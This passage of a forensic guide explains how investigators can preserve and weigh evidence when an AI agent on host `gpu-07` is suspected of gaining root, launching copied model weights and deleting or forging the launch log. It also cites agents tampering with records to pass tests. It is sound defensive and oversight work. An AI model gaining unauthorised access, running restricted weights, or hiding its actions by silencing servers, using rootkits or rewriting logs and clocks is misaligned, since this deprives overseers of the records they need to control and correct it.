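If the harness runs on another machine, investigators should block its connection to `gpu-07` and preserve the harness's machine too. Closing the agent's session normally could destroy the transcript, since some harnesses delete or rewrite session records in routine operation.

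| Action | What it keeps | What it destroys or risks |
|---|---|---|
| Pause the virtual machine | Memory, processes and disk as they were at that moment | Network connections, which time out at the other end |
| Isolate the host but leave it running | Memory and processes, for a while | Anything the host overwrites later; a program may react to the lost connection |
| Cut the power | Temporary files, and any memory contents that Linux had moved to disk | Everything else in memory; log lines not yet on disk; sometimes files that were open |
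| Shut down cleanly | Most ordinary files, in good order | Everything in memory; many temporary files; anything a shutdown script deletes |

A clean shutdown is usually the worst choice because it runs the host's own shutdown scripts, which an agent with root could have changed. Cutting the power stops those scripts from running. But if the disk is encrypted and the key was only in memory, nobody may be able to read the disk afterwards.

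Investigators can't always pause a machine. Public cloud services usually offer only suspend or hibernate functions that need the guest's operating system to cooperate, and their stop button normally requests a clean shutdown. A physical server has no hypervisor to pause it. In these cases, investigators should isolate the host by changing the network outside it, then capture its memory while it runs. Because some network filters block only new connections, investigators should also check that the agent's existing session has ended.

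### Memory before disk, with one exception

Brezinski and Killalea recommend collecting the processor's registers first, then memory and the list of processes, followed by temporary files, the disk, remote logs and backups. Kent and colleagues put network connections and login sessions before memory, because connections can time out. The order matters much less on a paused machine, since its memory and disk no longer change.

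Memory is copied before the disk because it may contain the best surviving evidence of the launch. If the copied server is still running, the kernel's memory includes its process number, account, parent process and start time. A start time of 02:10:03 would support the accusation even if the agent had deleted every log. Root can alter the kernel's memory, but that is much harder than deleting a line from a text file. Memory may also contain recent commands and log lines that never reached the disk.

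Suppose `gpu-07` has 1 TB of memory. Copying it over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 13 minutes. If the host keeps running, its memory changes during the copy, so different parts of the copy come from different moments. The capture program also overwrites a little of the memory. A copy made from the hypervisor while the machine is paused avoids both problems, but it normally leaves out GPU memory, which contains the loaded weights. Some hypervisors can't save the full state of a machine that controls a physical GPU directly, so operators should test whether theirs can before an incident.

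If the host has to stay in service, investigators who collect memory first could lose the launch entry. With Docker's `local` driver and the traffic in the earlier example, rotation deletes the entry at about 09:07, but the memory copy doesn't finish until 09:13. Investigators should copy the container's log files first, because they total about 100 MB and take only seconds to copy. This fits the advice of Kent and colleagues, who recommend ranking sources by likely value, volatility and effort, and note that log files on disk can be short-lived.

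### Why the host's own answers may be false

An investigator who uses `ps`, the command that lists processes, on a running host may get an incomplete list. The agent could have replaced `ps` with a version that leaves out the copied server, or altered a library that the genuine `ps` uses. Both guides therefore recommend running tools from read-only media, with the libraries built into each program.

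Even these tools get their information from the kernel. A rootkit is software that hides an intruder's activity, sometimes by changing the kernel itself. If the agent installed one that changes the kernel, a genuine `ps` would print the false list of processes that the kernel supplied.

A memory copy made from the hypervisor avoids this problem, because an analyst can search it for processes without using the guest's kernel. If the server is in the memory copy but missing from a `ps` list made at the same time, software on the host was probably hiding it. If the host can't be paused, scanning its network ports from another machine is an easier check, but a firewall may block the scan, and the scan may add lines to the server's log.

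Running commands on the host also changes the evidence. Logging in usually adds journal entries. Saving a file there can overwrite a deleted log, so investigators should send their output to another machine. Copying files with common tools such as `tar` can update the files' access times. Adding audit rules at 09:00 could alter evidence and alert the agent, as Kent and colleagues point out.

### Copying the disk from outside

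After saving the memory, investigators should take a snapshot of the disk through the hypervisor or the storage system while the machine is still paused. A snapshot preserves the disk's contents at one moment, normally including space that no file uses any more. Copying files from inside the guest would miss deleted logs and rely on the guest's kernel. Investigators should then copy the snapshot to storage that nobody can administer from `gpu-07`.

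Investigators should also check that the snapshot covers every disk. Cloud snapshots often leave out a rented machine's fast local disks, and those disks may lose their contents when the machine stops. An operator could easily have put model weights or container logs there.

On a physical server, investigators normally capture the memory, cut the power, and then copy each disk through a write-blocker, a device that prevents the copying computer from changing the disk.

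### Why restarting a container can erase its log

An operator who wants the service back quickly may restart the server's container. `docker restart` starts the same container again and keeps its log, but many deployment tools replace the container, which deletes the old log. Raising the log limit carries the same risk because it also requires a new container. Docker removes a container started with the `--rm` option, and its log, as soon as the container stops.

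Kubernetes can also restart containers automatically. If investigators freeze a container, it stops answering health checks. If the operator has set those checks to trigger restarts, the kubelet may replace the container after about 30 seconds. A second replacement normally deletes the first container's log.

Pausing the whole virtual machine stops the kubelet too, but only until someone resumes it. By default, Kubernetes marks most pods on an unreachable machine for deletion after about five minutes. If investigators later resume `gpu-07` with its network connected, the kubelet receives the deletion instruction and removes the pods and their logs.

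### Stopping deletion on other machines

Someone else should protect the records on other machines at the same time, because those machines will keep deleting old records on schedule while `gpu-07` is paused. NIST's *Guide to Computer Security Log Management* (2006) distinguishes log retention, which is routine archiving, from log preservation, which means keeping logs that the organisation would normally discard. The collector's administrator should stop all deletion of messages from `gpu-07`, including those sent well before 02:10. If the logs are in S3, a legal hold on each stored version prevents its deletion.

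The preservation order should cover the original messages as well as any processed copies. NIST notes that log systems may filter "standard informational entries" out of long-term storage, and this could remove vLLM's start-up lines, which are informational.

The storage service, network gateway, GPU scheduler and hypervisor may each have records of the launch, with different deletion dates. Investigators should also ask the agent's model provider to keep its stored records of the agent's calls. Another company may refuse to hand over records without a court order, so it helps to ask immediately that it preserve them and to settle access later.

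### Verifying the journals on another machine

Investigators should copy every journal file, including older ones and any that journald stored in memory. They should then check the seals on a separate machine, using systemd 255 or later and the verification key stored off the host. The host's own `journalctl` could falsely report that the seals are valid, and entering the key on `gpu-07` would expose it to any program the agent left there.

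The pause interrupted journald, so the newest file may look damaged near the end even if nobody tampered with it. Investigators should leave the original files unchanged, because restarting journald can rename an unfinished file and start another.

### Hashes and the chain of custody

As soon as each copy is complete, investigators should compute its SHA-256 hash and give the hash to someone outside the team. Both NIST guides from 2006 mention SHA-1, and the log guide also mentions MD5, but researchers have found different files with the same hash for both functions. Kent and colleagues recommend keeping a master copy and doing all analysis on a working copy. Even simple checks should use the working copy, because Linux can complete unfinished writes on a disk that is mounted read-only.

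A chain of custody is a record of everyone who has held the evidence and what they did with it. Brezinski and Killalea list what it should contain:

- who found and collected the evidence, where and when;
- who examined it, where and when;
- who held it during each period, and how they stored it;
- when and how it changed hands.

An entry for the memory copy might list the start and end times (09:02 and 09:15), the hypervisor and tool that made it, the investigator's name and the hash. Memory and log files may contain customers' requests, so access to them should be limited.

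The record should also include the difference between the host's clock and UTC. If the host's clock is 40 seconds fast at 09:00, an entry dated 02:10:14 may have been written at 02:09:34. The agent could have changed the clock between the entry and the check, so investigators should compare the corrected time with the entry's arrival time at the collector.

A matching hash and a complete custody record show that nobody changed the copy after 09:15, but not whether the agent changed the logs before 09:00.

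### Recovering a deleted log

Deleting a file on Linux removes its name, but the data stay on the disk until every program that has the file open closes it. If the server still has its deleted log open, an investigator on a live host can find the file with `lsof`, a command that lists open files, and copy the contents through the kernel's process directory. On a paused machine, the memory copy shows which file was open, and the disk snapshot contains most or all of the data. Killing the server would close the log and free its disk space. This method doesn't work if someone emptied the log instead of deleting it, because Linux then frees the old contents immediately.

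After Linux frees the space, the old text remains until something overwrites it. Kent and colleagues note that unused space can yield important data, so investigators can search the disk copy for text such as `vLLM server version`. At 4,000 bytes a second, the server would have written only about 92 MB between 02:37 and 09:00, so ordinary logging may have overwritten little on a large disk. But many Linux systems regularly issue discard commands for unused space on solid-state drives, after which the old text is usually unreadable. A recovered fragment may lack its original file name and time, and it could come from an earlier launch.

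Older snapshots and backups are more reliable if the agent couldn't change them. A backup from midnight is too early to contain the launch entry. A snapshot from 03:00 may contain it, but the agent already had root by then. The best snapshot would be one taken in the 27 minutes between the launch and the agent gaining root. Hourly snapshots have a 45% chance of falling in that period, while a 15-minute schedule always produces at least one. A 03:00 snapshot is still useful for finding changes the agent made to older log files between 03:00 and 09:00.

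Root on `gpu-07` can delete snapshots that the guest's own file system manages, but not those on the hypervisor or a separate storage system.

### What to set up before an incident

The 2006 log guide is still NIST's only finished edition. Scarfone and Souppaya (2023), in *Cybersecurity Log Management Planning Guide*, drafted a replacement that covers planning and leaves out most technical detail. According to NIST's *Log Management* (2021), a project page updated in November 2025, NIST was still working through public comments on the draft. Newer government guidance supports several of the measures below, which are roughly in order of value for cost:

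1. **Send logs to a separate collector.** This is the cheapest way to keep a launch entry that the agent can't later delete. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Information security manual* (2026) calls for sending logs as soon as possible after the events occur. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Best practices for event logging and threat detection*, which it wrote with agencies from the US, the UK and other countries in 2024, recommends a separate or segmented network and strict limits on who can delete logs.
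2. **Keep logs for longer and synchronise the clocks.** OMB's *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (2026), a memo from the White House budget office, requires US federal agencies to store enough log data to investigate a compromise. The minimum is six months of searchable logs, according to Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026). The 2024 guidance warns that organisations can take up to 18 months to discover an incident. At 20 lines a second and 200 bytes a line, one host needs about 63 GB for six months and 190 GB for 18.
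3. **Record program starts and send heartbeats.** These need only a few audit rules and a small scheduled service. They make it easier to tell a missing launch from a logging failure.
4. **Turn on journal sealing and store the verification key elsewhere.** Sealing costs almost nothing on distributions that support it, but it is worth less than a copy on another machine.
5. **Lock the collector's stored logs.** Write-once storage also protects them from an agent or employee who gains control of the collector.
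6. **Practise the procedure.** Operators should know who may pause a production host, whether the hypervisor can copy its memory and where the trusted tools are. Scarfone and Souppaya also recommend working out in advance how to carry out a log preservation order. A guide from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, includes tools for assessing an organisation's logging, according to Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government*.
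7. **Take frequent snapshots from outside the guest.** A snapshot every 15 minutes uses more storage than text logs, but it can preserve evidence that the host never logged, such as the copied weights or a script that printed a false launch entry.

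## What a missing or inconsistent launch entry shows

Suppose that investigators have preserved the records of `gpu-07` and found no launch entry for 02:10. The accuser says that the agent launched a copied model and deleted the entry. The defender says that no server started, so there was nothing to record. Four explanations fit the missing entry:

- **No launch.** No copied model started at 02:10.
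- **No logging.** A server started, but no recorder wrote a launch entry, perhaps because the server printed only warnings.
- **Accidental loss.** A recorder wrote the entry, but rotation, a crash or another ordinary failure destroyed it.
- **Removal.** A recorder wrote the entry, and somebody deleted it.

Investigators also need to be clear about where they looked. *More on the question 'When does absence of evidence constitute evidence of…'* (Taroni, Bozza and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes negative evidence, where someone searches for a trace and doesn't find it, from missing evidence, where nobody has reported a result or even searched. The absence of a launch entry can be negative evidence if investigators have read the journal in full for 02:10, but not if the operator never handed the journal over, because the journal may contain the entry.

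### How far an absence should change the estimate

According to a common saying, absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. Taroni and colleagues show that this is often wrong. A missing launch entry is evidence against a launch if the entry is less likely to be missing after a launch than when there was none. Bayes' theorem gives the size of the effect. If L is a launch and A is the absence of an entry:

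Pr(L | A) ÷ Pr(no L | A) = [Pr(L) ÷ Pr(no L)] × [Pr(A | L) ÷ Pr(A | no L)]

The vertical bar means "given". The left side is the odds of a launch once investigators know the entry is missing, and the first bracket is the odds before they knew. The second bracket is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a missing entry if there was a launch divided by the probability of a missing entry if there wasn't.

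Suppose that the other evidence had led investigators to put the probability of a launch at 0.30. If there was no launch, the entry is certain to be missing, assuming nobody planted one, so Pr(A | no L) is 1. The likelihood ratio is then simply q, the probability that a launch would leave no entry:

| Probability that a launch leaves no entry (q) | Odds of a launch after the search | Probability of a launch |
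|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.429 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.214 | about 0.18 |
| 0.02 | 0.0086 | about 0.008 |

The first row fits the Kubernetes host whose log files had already rotated past 02:10 before investigators arrived. They would have found no entry even if a launch had occurred, so the missing entry is not evidence either way. The last row might fit a host whose logging settings are known and whose collector has every message from before 02:37. Under these assumptions, a missing entry never makes a launch more likely than it was before the search.

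Courts have struggled with the same reasoning. *Digital evidence, ‘absence’ of data and ambiguous patterns of reasoning* (Biedermann and Vuille, 2016) discusses a man whom Swiss prosecutors suspected of throwing a hand grenade at his estranged wife. Police found no signal from his mobile devices at the scene, and the court remarked that this did not necessarily exclude his presence. Biedermann and Vuille agree, but object that the court should also have considered how the missing signal could support his defence. It does so if a signal was more likely with him there. Their example probabilities give a likelihood ratio of about 0.11, so the missing signal would cut the odds that he was the attacker to about a ninth of their previous value.

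They add that someone who plans a crime may switch off his phone. If the attacker would have left no signal anyway, its absence isn't evidence either way. An agent can similarly hide a server by starting it with a setting that suppresses the start-up lines. Suppose the probability q that a launch leaves no entry is 0.02 for an ordinary launch, but there is a 30% chance that this agent would have silenced the server. Then q rises to 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.02 = 0.314, and the probability that a launch happened, given that the search found no entry, is about 0.12 instead of 0.008. The kernel's audit record of the program start is more useful here, because an ordinary user can't turn it off.

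What a missing entry shows also depends on what the parties dispute. In one of Taroni and colleagues' examples, everyone agrees that an attacker spat on the victim, but the suspect denies being the attacker. Finding no foreign DNA on the victim's shirt is neutral, because another attacker would have been just as likely to leave none. Similarly, if both sides accept that a copied server ran at 02:10 and disagree only about whether the agent or another user started it, the missing entry doesn't help decide between them unless one was better able to suppress or delete it.

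### Where the probability of a silent launch comes from

All these probabilities are assumptions. In a real case, q has to come from the host's configuration and from what the agent could reach. It combines the three ways in which a launch can leave no entry:

q = 1 − (1 − u)(1 − l)(1 − r)

Here u is the probability that no recorder wrote the entry, l is the probability of accidental loss if one did, and r is the probability that somebody removed the entry if it had survived. Suppose that u is 0.10, l is 0.20 and r is 0.30. Then q is 0.496, close to the middle row of the earlier table. With the same prior of 0.30, the four explanations now have these probabilities:

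| Explanation | Calculation before scaling | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| No launch | 0.70 | 82.5% |
| No logging | 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.030 | 3.5% |
| Accidental loss | 0.30 × 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.054 | 6.4% |
| Removal | 0.30 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.065 | 7.6% |

Removal is the likeliest of the three explanations that involve a launch, but no launch at all is more than ten times as likely.

Investigators can estimate the part of q that comes from ordinary logging failures and losses by starting test servers on a rebuilt copy of the host. If two launches out of 100 leave no entry, the estimate is 0.02, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.002 to 0.07. The probability of a launch would then be between about 0.1% and 3%. These tests can't measure how likely this agent was to silence the server or delete the entry.

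It is best to estimate q before searching the log. Biedermann and Vuille call this pre-assessment and recommend it because people who already know the result can easily find a reason why their preferred explanation predicted it. An accuser who would have treated a launch entry as proof can't also claim that a missing entry proves a cover-up.

A second missing entry may add little evidence to the first. If the journal and the container log each have a q of 0.02 and fail independently, the combined q is 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004. But if launches that go unrecorded are usually missed because the server printed nothing, both logs will usually miss the same launches, and the combined q stays close to 0.02. Someone with root access to the host could also delete both local records.

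The likelihood ratio is an established method in forensic science. ISO (2025) sets requirements for interpreting observations in every forensic discipline, and *Best practice for forensic anthropology reporting* describes its method as the likelihood-ratio framework. *Providing a Forensic Expert Opinion on the “Degree of Force”* explains that an expert normally supplies only the ratio, because the prior depends on evidence outside the expert's field. In *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*, NIST statisticians Lund and Iyer (2017) object that the expert's ratio depends on personal assumptions too. They want experts to show how much it varies under other reasonable assumptions, which here means giving a range for q.

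Investigators have no published error rates for host logs. Schramp and Gruber (2026) reviewed thirteen studies that calculated likelihood ratios for digital traces and found none that covered log data or operating-system traces. Nobody had validated any of the thirteen methods under real casework conditions. A figure such as 0.008 is therefore the result of a set of assumptions, and a court shouldn't treat it as a measured probability.

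### Supported, contradicted or undecidable

An auditor may need a verdict instead of a probability. Yue Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, set out rules for reaching one. (They are not the team that built Nitro.) Before anyone reads the records, the parties have to fix four things: the policy and its version, the actions and period the claim covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for deciding. For a claim that every action met the policy, there are three possible verdicts:

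- **Contradicted**, if the records establish at least one violation.
- **Supported**, if the records capture every relevant action and each one met the policy.
- **Undecidable** in all other cases. The auditor then names the record that is missing.

The main example is an invented firm that says a person approves every external email its agent sends. The agent's log has a valid signature and lists three emails with attachments, but the mail gateway recorded four from the same account. Either the log is incomplete despite its valid signature, or someone else used the account. The gateway's record doesn't identify who sent the fourth email, so the verdict on it is undecidable.

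A short proof shows that integrity can't establish completeness. Yue Zhao and colleagues call a rule sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when it is false. Suppose two histories would leave identical records, but the claim is true in only one of them. The rule's verdict depends only on the records, so it must be the same for both histories. "Supported" would be wrong in one history and "contradicted" in the other, so a sound rule must return "undecidable".

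In one possible history of a night on `gpu-07`, there is no launch. In the other, a Python process that was already running loads the copied weights and prints nothing. journald receives the same messages in both histories, so the entries, seals and checkpoints can be identical. An auditor could verify all of them and still not know which history happened. A stronger seal would not change this. *Auditable Agents* (2026), an earlier framework from the same project, grades records from unprotected through append-only and hash-chained to signed, and the proof applies to every grade, including signed records. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) already relies on this result in its analysis of what decision records must preserve.

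The proof depends on a simplified model in which the audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, may leave actions out of its records but never invents any. In this model, independent writers accurately record whatever passes through them, and the audited party can't alter their records. Yue Zhao and colleagues haven't tested the method on real cases.

Both assumptions need care when a launch is disputed. An agent can print a false start-up line, so the assumption that it never invents an action fails. The result about completeness still holds, because giving the agent more ways to deceive doesn't make its records more complete. But the rule for contradiction changes, and a line that only the agent could have written no longer establishes a launch, since a script could print the same text. The host's own recorders also count as independent writers only until 02:37.

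### "No copied model was launched on this host"

Before anyone can audit this claim, the parties have to agree on what it means. "Copied model" should cover converted versions of the restricted weights as well as exact copies. "Launched" should mean that a server finished loading the model. They also need to name a host and a period, such as `gpu-07` from 02:00 to 02:37. The parties need to list the records and who writes them, for example the audit records at the collector, the storage service's log and the readings from a separate power meter.

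The verdict then depends on the evidence:

| Evidence for 02:00 to 02:37 | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The sealed journal verifies and has no launch entry | Undecidable | A server may have printed nothing |
| The collector has a complete series of audit records, and none shows a server starting | Undecidable | A program that was already running could have loaded the weights |
| The hypervisor's log shows that the virtual machine was off throughout | Supported | No program could run on it |
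| Independent records establish that a server finished loading the restricted weights | Contradicted | One launch is enough |

If the power meter shows that every GPU was idle throughout, it could support the narrower claim that no copied model was running on the host's GPUs. A small model could still have run slowly on the CPU. Yue Zhao and colleagues similarly narrow their claim about email by excluding emails without attachments.

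One proven launch is enough to contradict the claim, but supporting it requires evidence about everything that ran on the host, so the defender has the harder task if the parties demand a verdict of "supported". An undecidable verdict doesn't mean the agent is guilty. Yue Zhao and colleagues say that when a log that should contain an approval is lost, reporting a violation would be an error, because the approval may have existed. They treat the lost log as a separate failure of record-keeping.

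A claim can be undecidable even when the evidence strongly favors one answer. With a q of 0.02, investigators would put the probability of a launch at less than 1%, although a silent launch would still fit the records. That estimate might be enough to decide whether to restart a service, but it wouldn't justify a public statement that nobody had launched a copied model.

*SoK: Timestamps Are Not a Time Model* (Heinzl and Nissl, 2026) examined 52 papers on systems that analyse host records. None specified when its conclusions would still hold if records arrived late or went missing. A tool that reports no launch because none was recorded relies on the assumption that the records are complete. An alert-free night on `gpu-07` is weak evidence unless someone can justify that assumption.

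### Clocks, counters and records that disagree

Sometimes the records exist but are inconsistent. A launch entry may have an impossible time, or one recorder may have logged the launch while another didn't. *Beyond timestamps* (Dreier, Vanini and colleagues, 2024) suggests separating a machine's different sources of information about the order of events before comparing them. These sources include clock times, sequence numbers and the position of a line in a file, and someone who changes a timestamp may overlook the other two.

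Each mismatch below has an innocent reading and a suspicious one:

| What doesn't fit | Innocent reading | Suspicious reading | Record that would help decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wall clock jumps back between two entries | The time service corrected a fast clock | Somebody changed the clock to misdate an entry | Arrival times at the collector |
| The boot identifier changes soon after 02:10 | A crash or an update restarted the host | The agent restarted it to unlock the audit rules or erase a journal in memory | The collector's copy of the last commands before the restart |
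| The launch entry has a different boot identifier from the entries around it | An analyst merged files from two hosts | Somebody copied an entry from an earlier launch | The original journal files in the disk snapshot |
| Journal sequence numbers skip | The missing entries are in another journal file | Somebody removed them | Every journal file, and the collector's copy |
| The process number is far out of order | The numbering restarted, or the number comes from inside a container | Somebody invented the number or wrote the entry later | The audit record of the process starting |
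| There is an audit record of the server starting but no server line | The server printed only warnings, or failed early | Somebody deleted the line | Other output from the same process |
| There is a server line but no audit record | The audit rule was inactive, or the kernel lost the record | A script printed the line, or somebody deleted the audit record | journald's details about the sender, and audit records from the same minute |

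A clock change is often the easiest to reconstruct, because journald also records a monotonic time, counted from the last boot. Suppose that two neighbouring entries have these times:

| Entry | Wall clock | Monotonic time |
|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat | 02:09:50 | 812,000 seconds |
| Launch | 02:10:14 | 814,424 seconds |

The wall clock advanced 24 seconds while the monotonic clock advanced 2,424. Somebody or something set the wall clock back 2,400 seconds (40 minutes) between the two entries. If the wall clock was right at the heartbeat, journald actually recorded the launch at 02:50:14, after the agent became root.

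The time service could also have made this change if the clock had been 40 minutes fast, and the heartbeat's arrival time shows whether it was. If the collector received the heartbeat at 02:09:50, the clock was right before the change and wrong after it. If the collector received it at 01:29:50, the clock had been fast, and the launch time of 02:10:14 is correct. Vanini, Hargreaves and Breitinger (2024), in *Evaluating tamper resistance of digital forensic artifacts during event reconstruction*, describe such a pair of times, one from the machine's own clock and one from outside, as a time anchor. They treat a mismatch as a sign of tampering but note that clocks drift, so a difference of a few seconds is weak evidence of it.

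Clock error also limits comparisons between machines. Suppose the host logs that a model finished loading at 02:11:02, but the storage service logs that the weights finished arriving at 02:11:10. A server can't finish loading weights before they arrive, so one record seems false. But according to Heinzl and Nissl, two timestamps establish an order only if they differ by more than the combined error of both clocks. If each clock may be wrong by up to ten seconds, the difference has to exceed 20 seconds, so these two records, eight seconds apart, don't contradict each other. Heinzl and Nissl cite a 2007 study in which only about 74% of some 8,000 web servers were within ten seconds of a reference clock.

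A virtual machine's clocks can also disagree after a pause. The monotonic clock may stop while the machine is paused, and the wall clock jumps forward when the time service corrects it. The hypervisor's log should record the pause.

Investigators need all the journal files to interpret a gap in the sequence numbers, because journald numbers its entries in one series but may put ordinary users' messages in separate files. If entries 90,311 to 90,330 are missing from the system journal, some or all of them may be in the file for the agent's account. If investigators find five there and the other 15 are in no file and not at the collector, rotation is an unlikely explanation, because it wouldn't normally cut entries from the middle of a series.

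A gap like this, unlike a missing launch entry alone, can raise the probability of a launch. Suppose investigators put the probability of such a gap around 02:10 at 0.3 if there was a launch and 0.1 if there wasn't. The likelihood ratio is then 3, which raises a prior of 0.30 to about 0.56. They shouldn't also multiply by q, because the gap already explains why an entry that fell within it is missing, and they would be counting the same fact twice.

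Process numbers are easy to misread. Linux normally assigns them in rising order and returns to low numbers after reaching a maximum. A process keeps the number it gets when it starts, so a server started the previous day will still have that day's number on every line it writes at 02:10. A server in a container may also print its process number as 1 while the host's records show 4133 for the same process.

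When the audit log and the server's output disagree, the surrounding records often show why. If the audit log has dozens of other program starts from 02:10 but none for vLLM, the audit rule was working. A server line from the same minute then needs another explanation, such as a script or a process that was already running. If the audit log has no program starts for that hour, the missing vLLM record is weak evidence about this server.

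Consistent records can also be false. According to Vanini and colleagues, experiments suggest that people who forge timestamps usually leave some inconsistency, especially in file metadata. But Heinzl and Nissl point out that a forged series of times can fit together perfectly. An agent with root access and several hours could rewrite the wall-clock times, monotonic times and sequence numbers with one program.

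### Altering a log and hiding a launch are separate claims

"The agent covered up the launch" combines four claims, and each needs its own evidence.

A missing or inconsistent launch entry may mean that the log was altered. The best evidence of this is an earlier copy, which investigators can compare with the current version line by line. Vanini and colleagues describe a similar approach in a dispute between the World Anti-Doping Agency and its Russian counterpart. Examiners recovered older versions of databases to find records that someone had added, changed or deleted. They also compared timestamps in the databases with those on the file system to detect backdating. Without an earlier copy, investigators may have to rely on a failed seal or a gap in the numbering, which is weaker evidence because faults can cause either one.

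The agent may have altered the log. Its root access at 02:37 shows that it could have done so, but an administrator, another intruder or a clean-up script may have had the same access. A recorded command that edits the file is much stronger evidence, particularly if the collector or the model provider has a copy. Criminal courts face a similar problem when a defendant blames malware for what happened on a computer. *Evaluating digital forensic findings in Trojan horse defense cases using Bayesian networks* proposes comparing how likely the findings are, taken together, under each explanation. Here, investigators would compare an edit from the agent's session with an edit from each other user account that had write access.

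An agent may delete log entries to hide something, to free disk space, or to reset a failed task. Removing only the lines from 02:10 to 02:12 fits concealment better than clearing the whole log directory when the disk is full. The transcript may contain the agent's stated reason, but that reason could be false or incomplete.

An agent that deliberately deleted log entries may have been hiding a launch, its route to root access, or a failed test. METR found agents tampering with records to get a passing score. Deliberate deletion therefore establishes a launch only in combination with evidence of a server, such as transferred weights or a busy GPU. Storage and power records can also establish a launch when nobody altered any log.

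Suppose investigators give the first of four claims a probability of 0.9, and the next three 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5, each assuming the earlier claims are true. The probability that all four are true is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5, or about 0.25, so the complete accusation is probably false even though each claim is at least 50% likely given the ones before it.

A log analyst can often establish that a file changed and sometimes which account changed it, but usually needs evidence from outside the log to establish whether the agent meant to deceive anyone. Forensic scientists separate similar questions about DNA. *Interpretation of DNA data within the context of UK forensic science* distinguishes whose DNA it is, what activity left it there and whether that activity was an offence, and leaves the last question to the court.

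### When the launch entry is there

Suppose the journal does contain a launch entry for 02:10. The same rule applies, using the probability of seeing the entry instead of the probability of its absence. If q is 0.02, a real launch would leave an entry 98% of the time. The more important probability is that such an entry would appear without a completed launch, either because a load failed or because somebody planted the line.

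The probability of finding a launch line without a completed launch depends on which line investigators have found. A failed start can also produce vLLM's "serving model" line. Suppose this line appears with probability 0.98 after a real launch and 0.2 without a completed one. The likelihood ratio is 0.98 ÷ 0.2 = 4.9, which raises a prior of 0.30 to about 0.68. If the probabilities for the later line with the server's address are 0.98 and 0.01, the ratio is 98 and the same prior rises to about 0.98. These inputs are also assumptions, and 0.01 would be far too low for a log that anybody could edit.

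A failed load normally leaves other signs. The server may report an error, such as too little GPU memory, and its process may exit within seconds. A supervisor such as systemd may then restart it, leaving several opening lines close together, none followed by an address line. Answered requests are good evidence that the load succeeded, provided this process answered them and not another server on the same port. If the server's output is incomplete, a power meter can help, because a short burst of activity followed by an idle GPU is more consistent with a failed load than with hours of serving.

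Somebody may have planted the entry to blame the agent, or the agent may have planted it to blame another user. Investigators can first check the details journald recorded about the sender, then compare the entry with the traces a real launch would have left elsewhere. For example, loading a 140 GB model in three seconds requires reading about 47 GB a second, which is several times faster than a single solid-state drive can manage. That alone doesn't prove forgery, because the weights may already have been in the host's memory after a recent copy. But if the load time and memory use match an earlier launch to the last digit, somebody may have copied the old lines and changed the date.

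Vanini and colleagues explain that evidence is stronger when several independent sources agree, and stronger still when those sources are hard to tamper with. A launch entry at the collector that matches the storage and power records is therefore much better evidence than three matching files on the host's disk at 09:00, because one program running as root could have written all three files.

Even if an entry is genuine and the load completed, the model loaded may not have been a copied one. The path `/srv/test` could have held an approved model that a colleague was testing, and the scheduler may have a matching job. To rule this out, investigators would need the file's hash from a snapshot taken close to 02:10.
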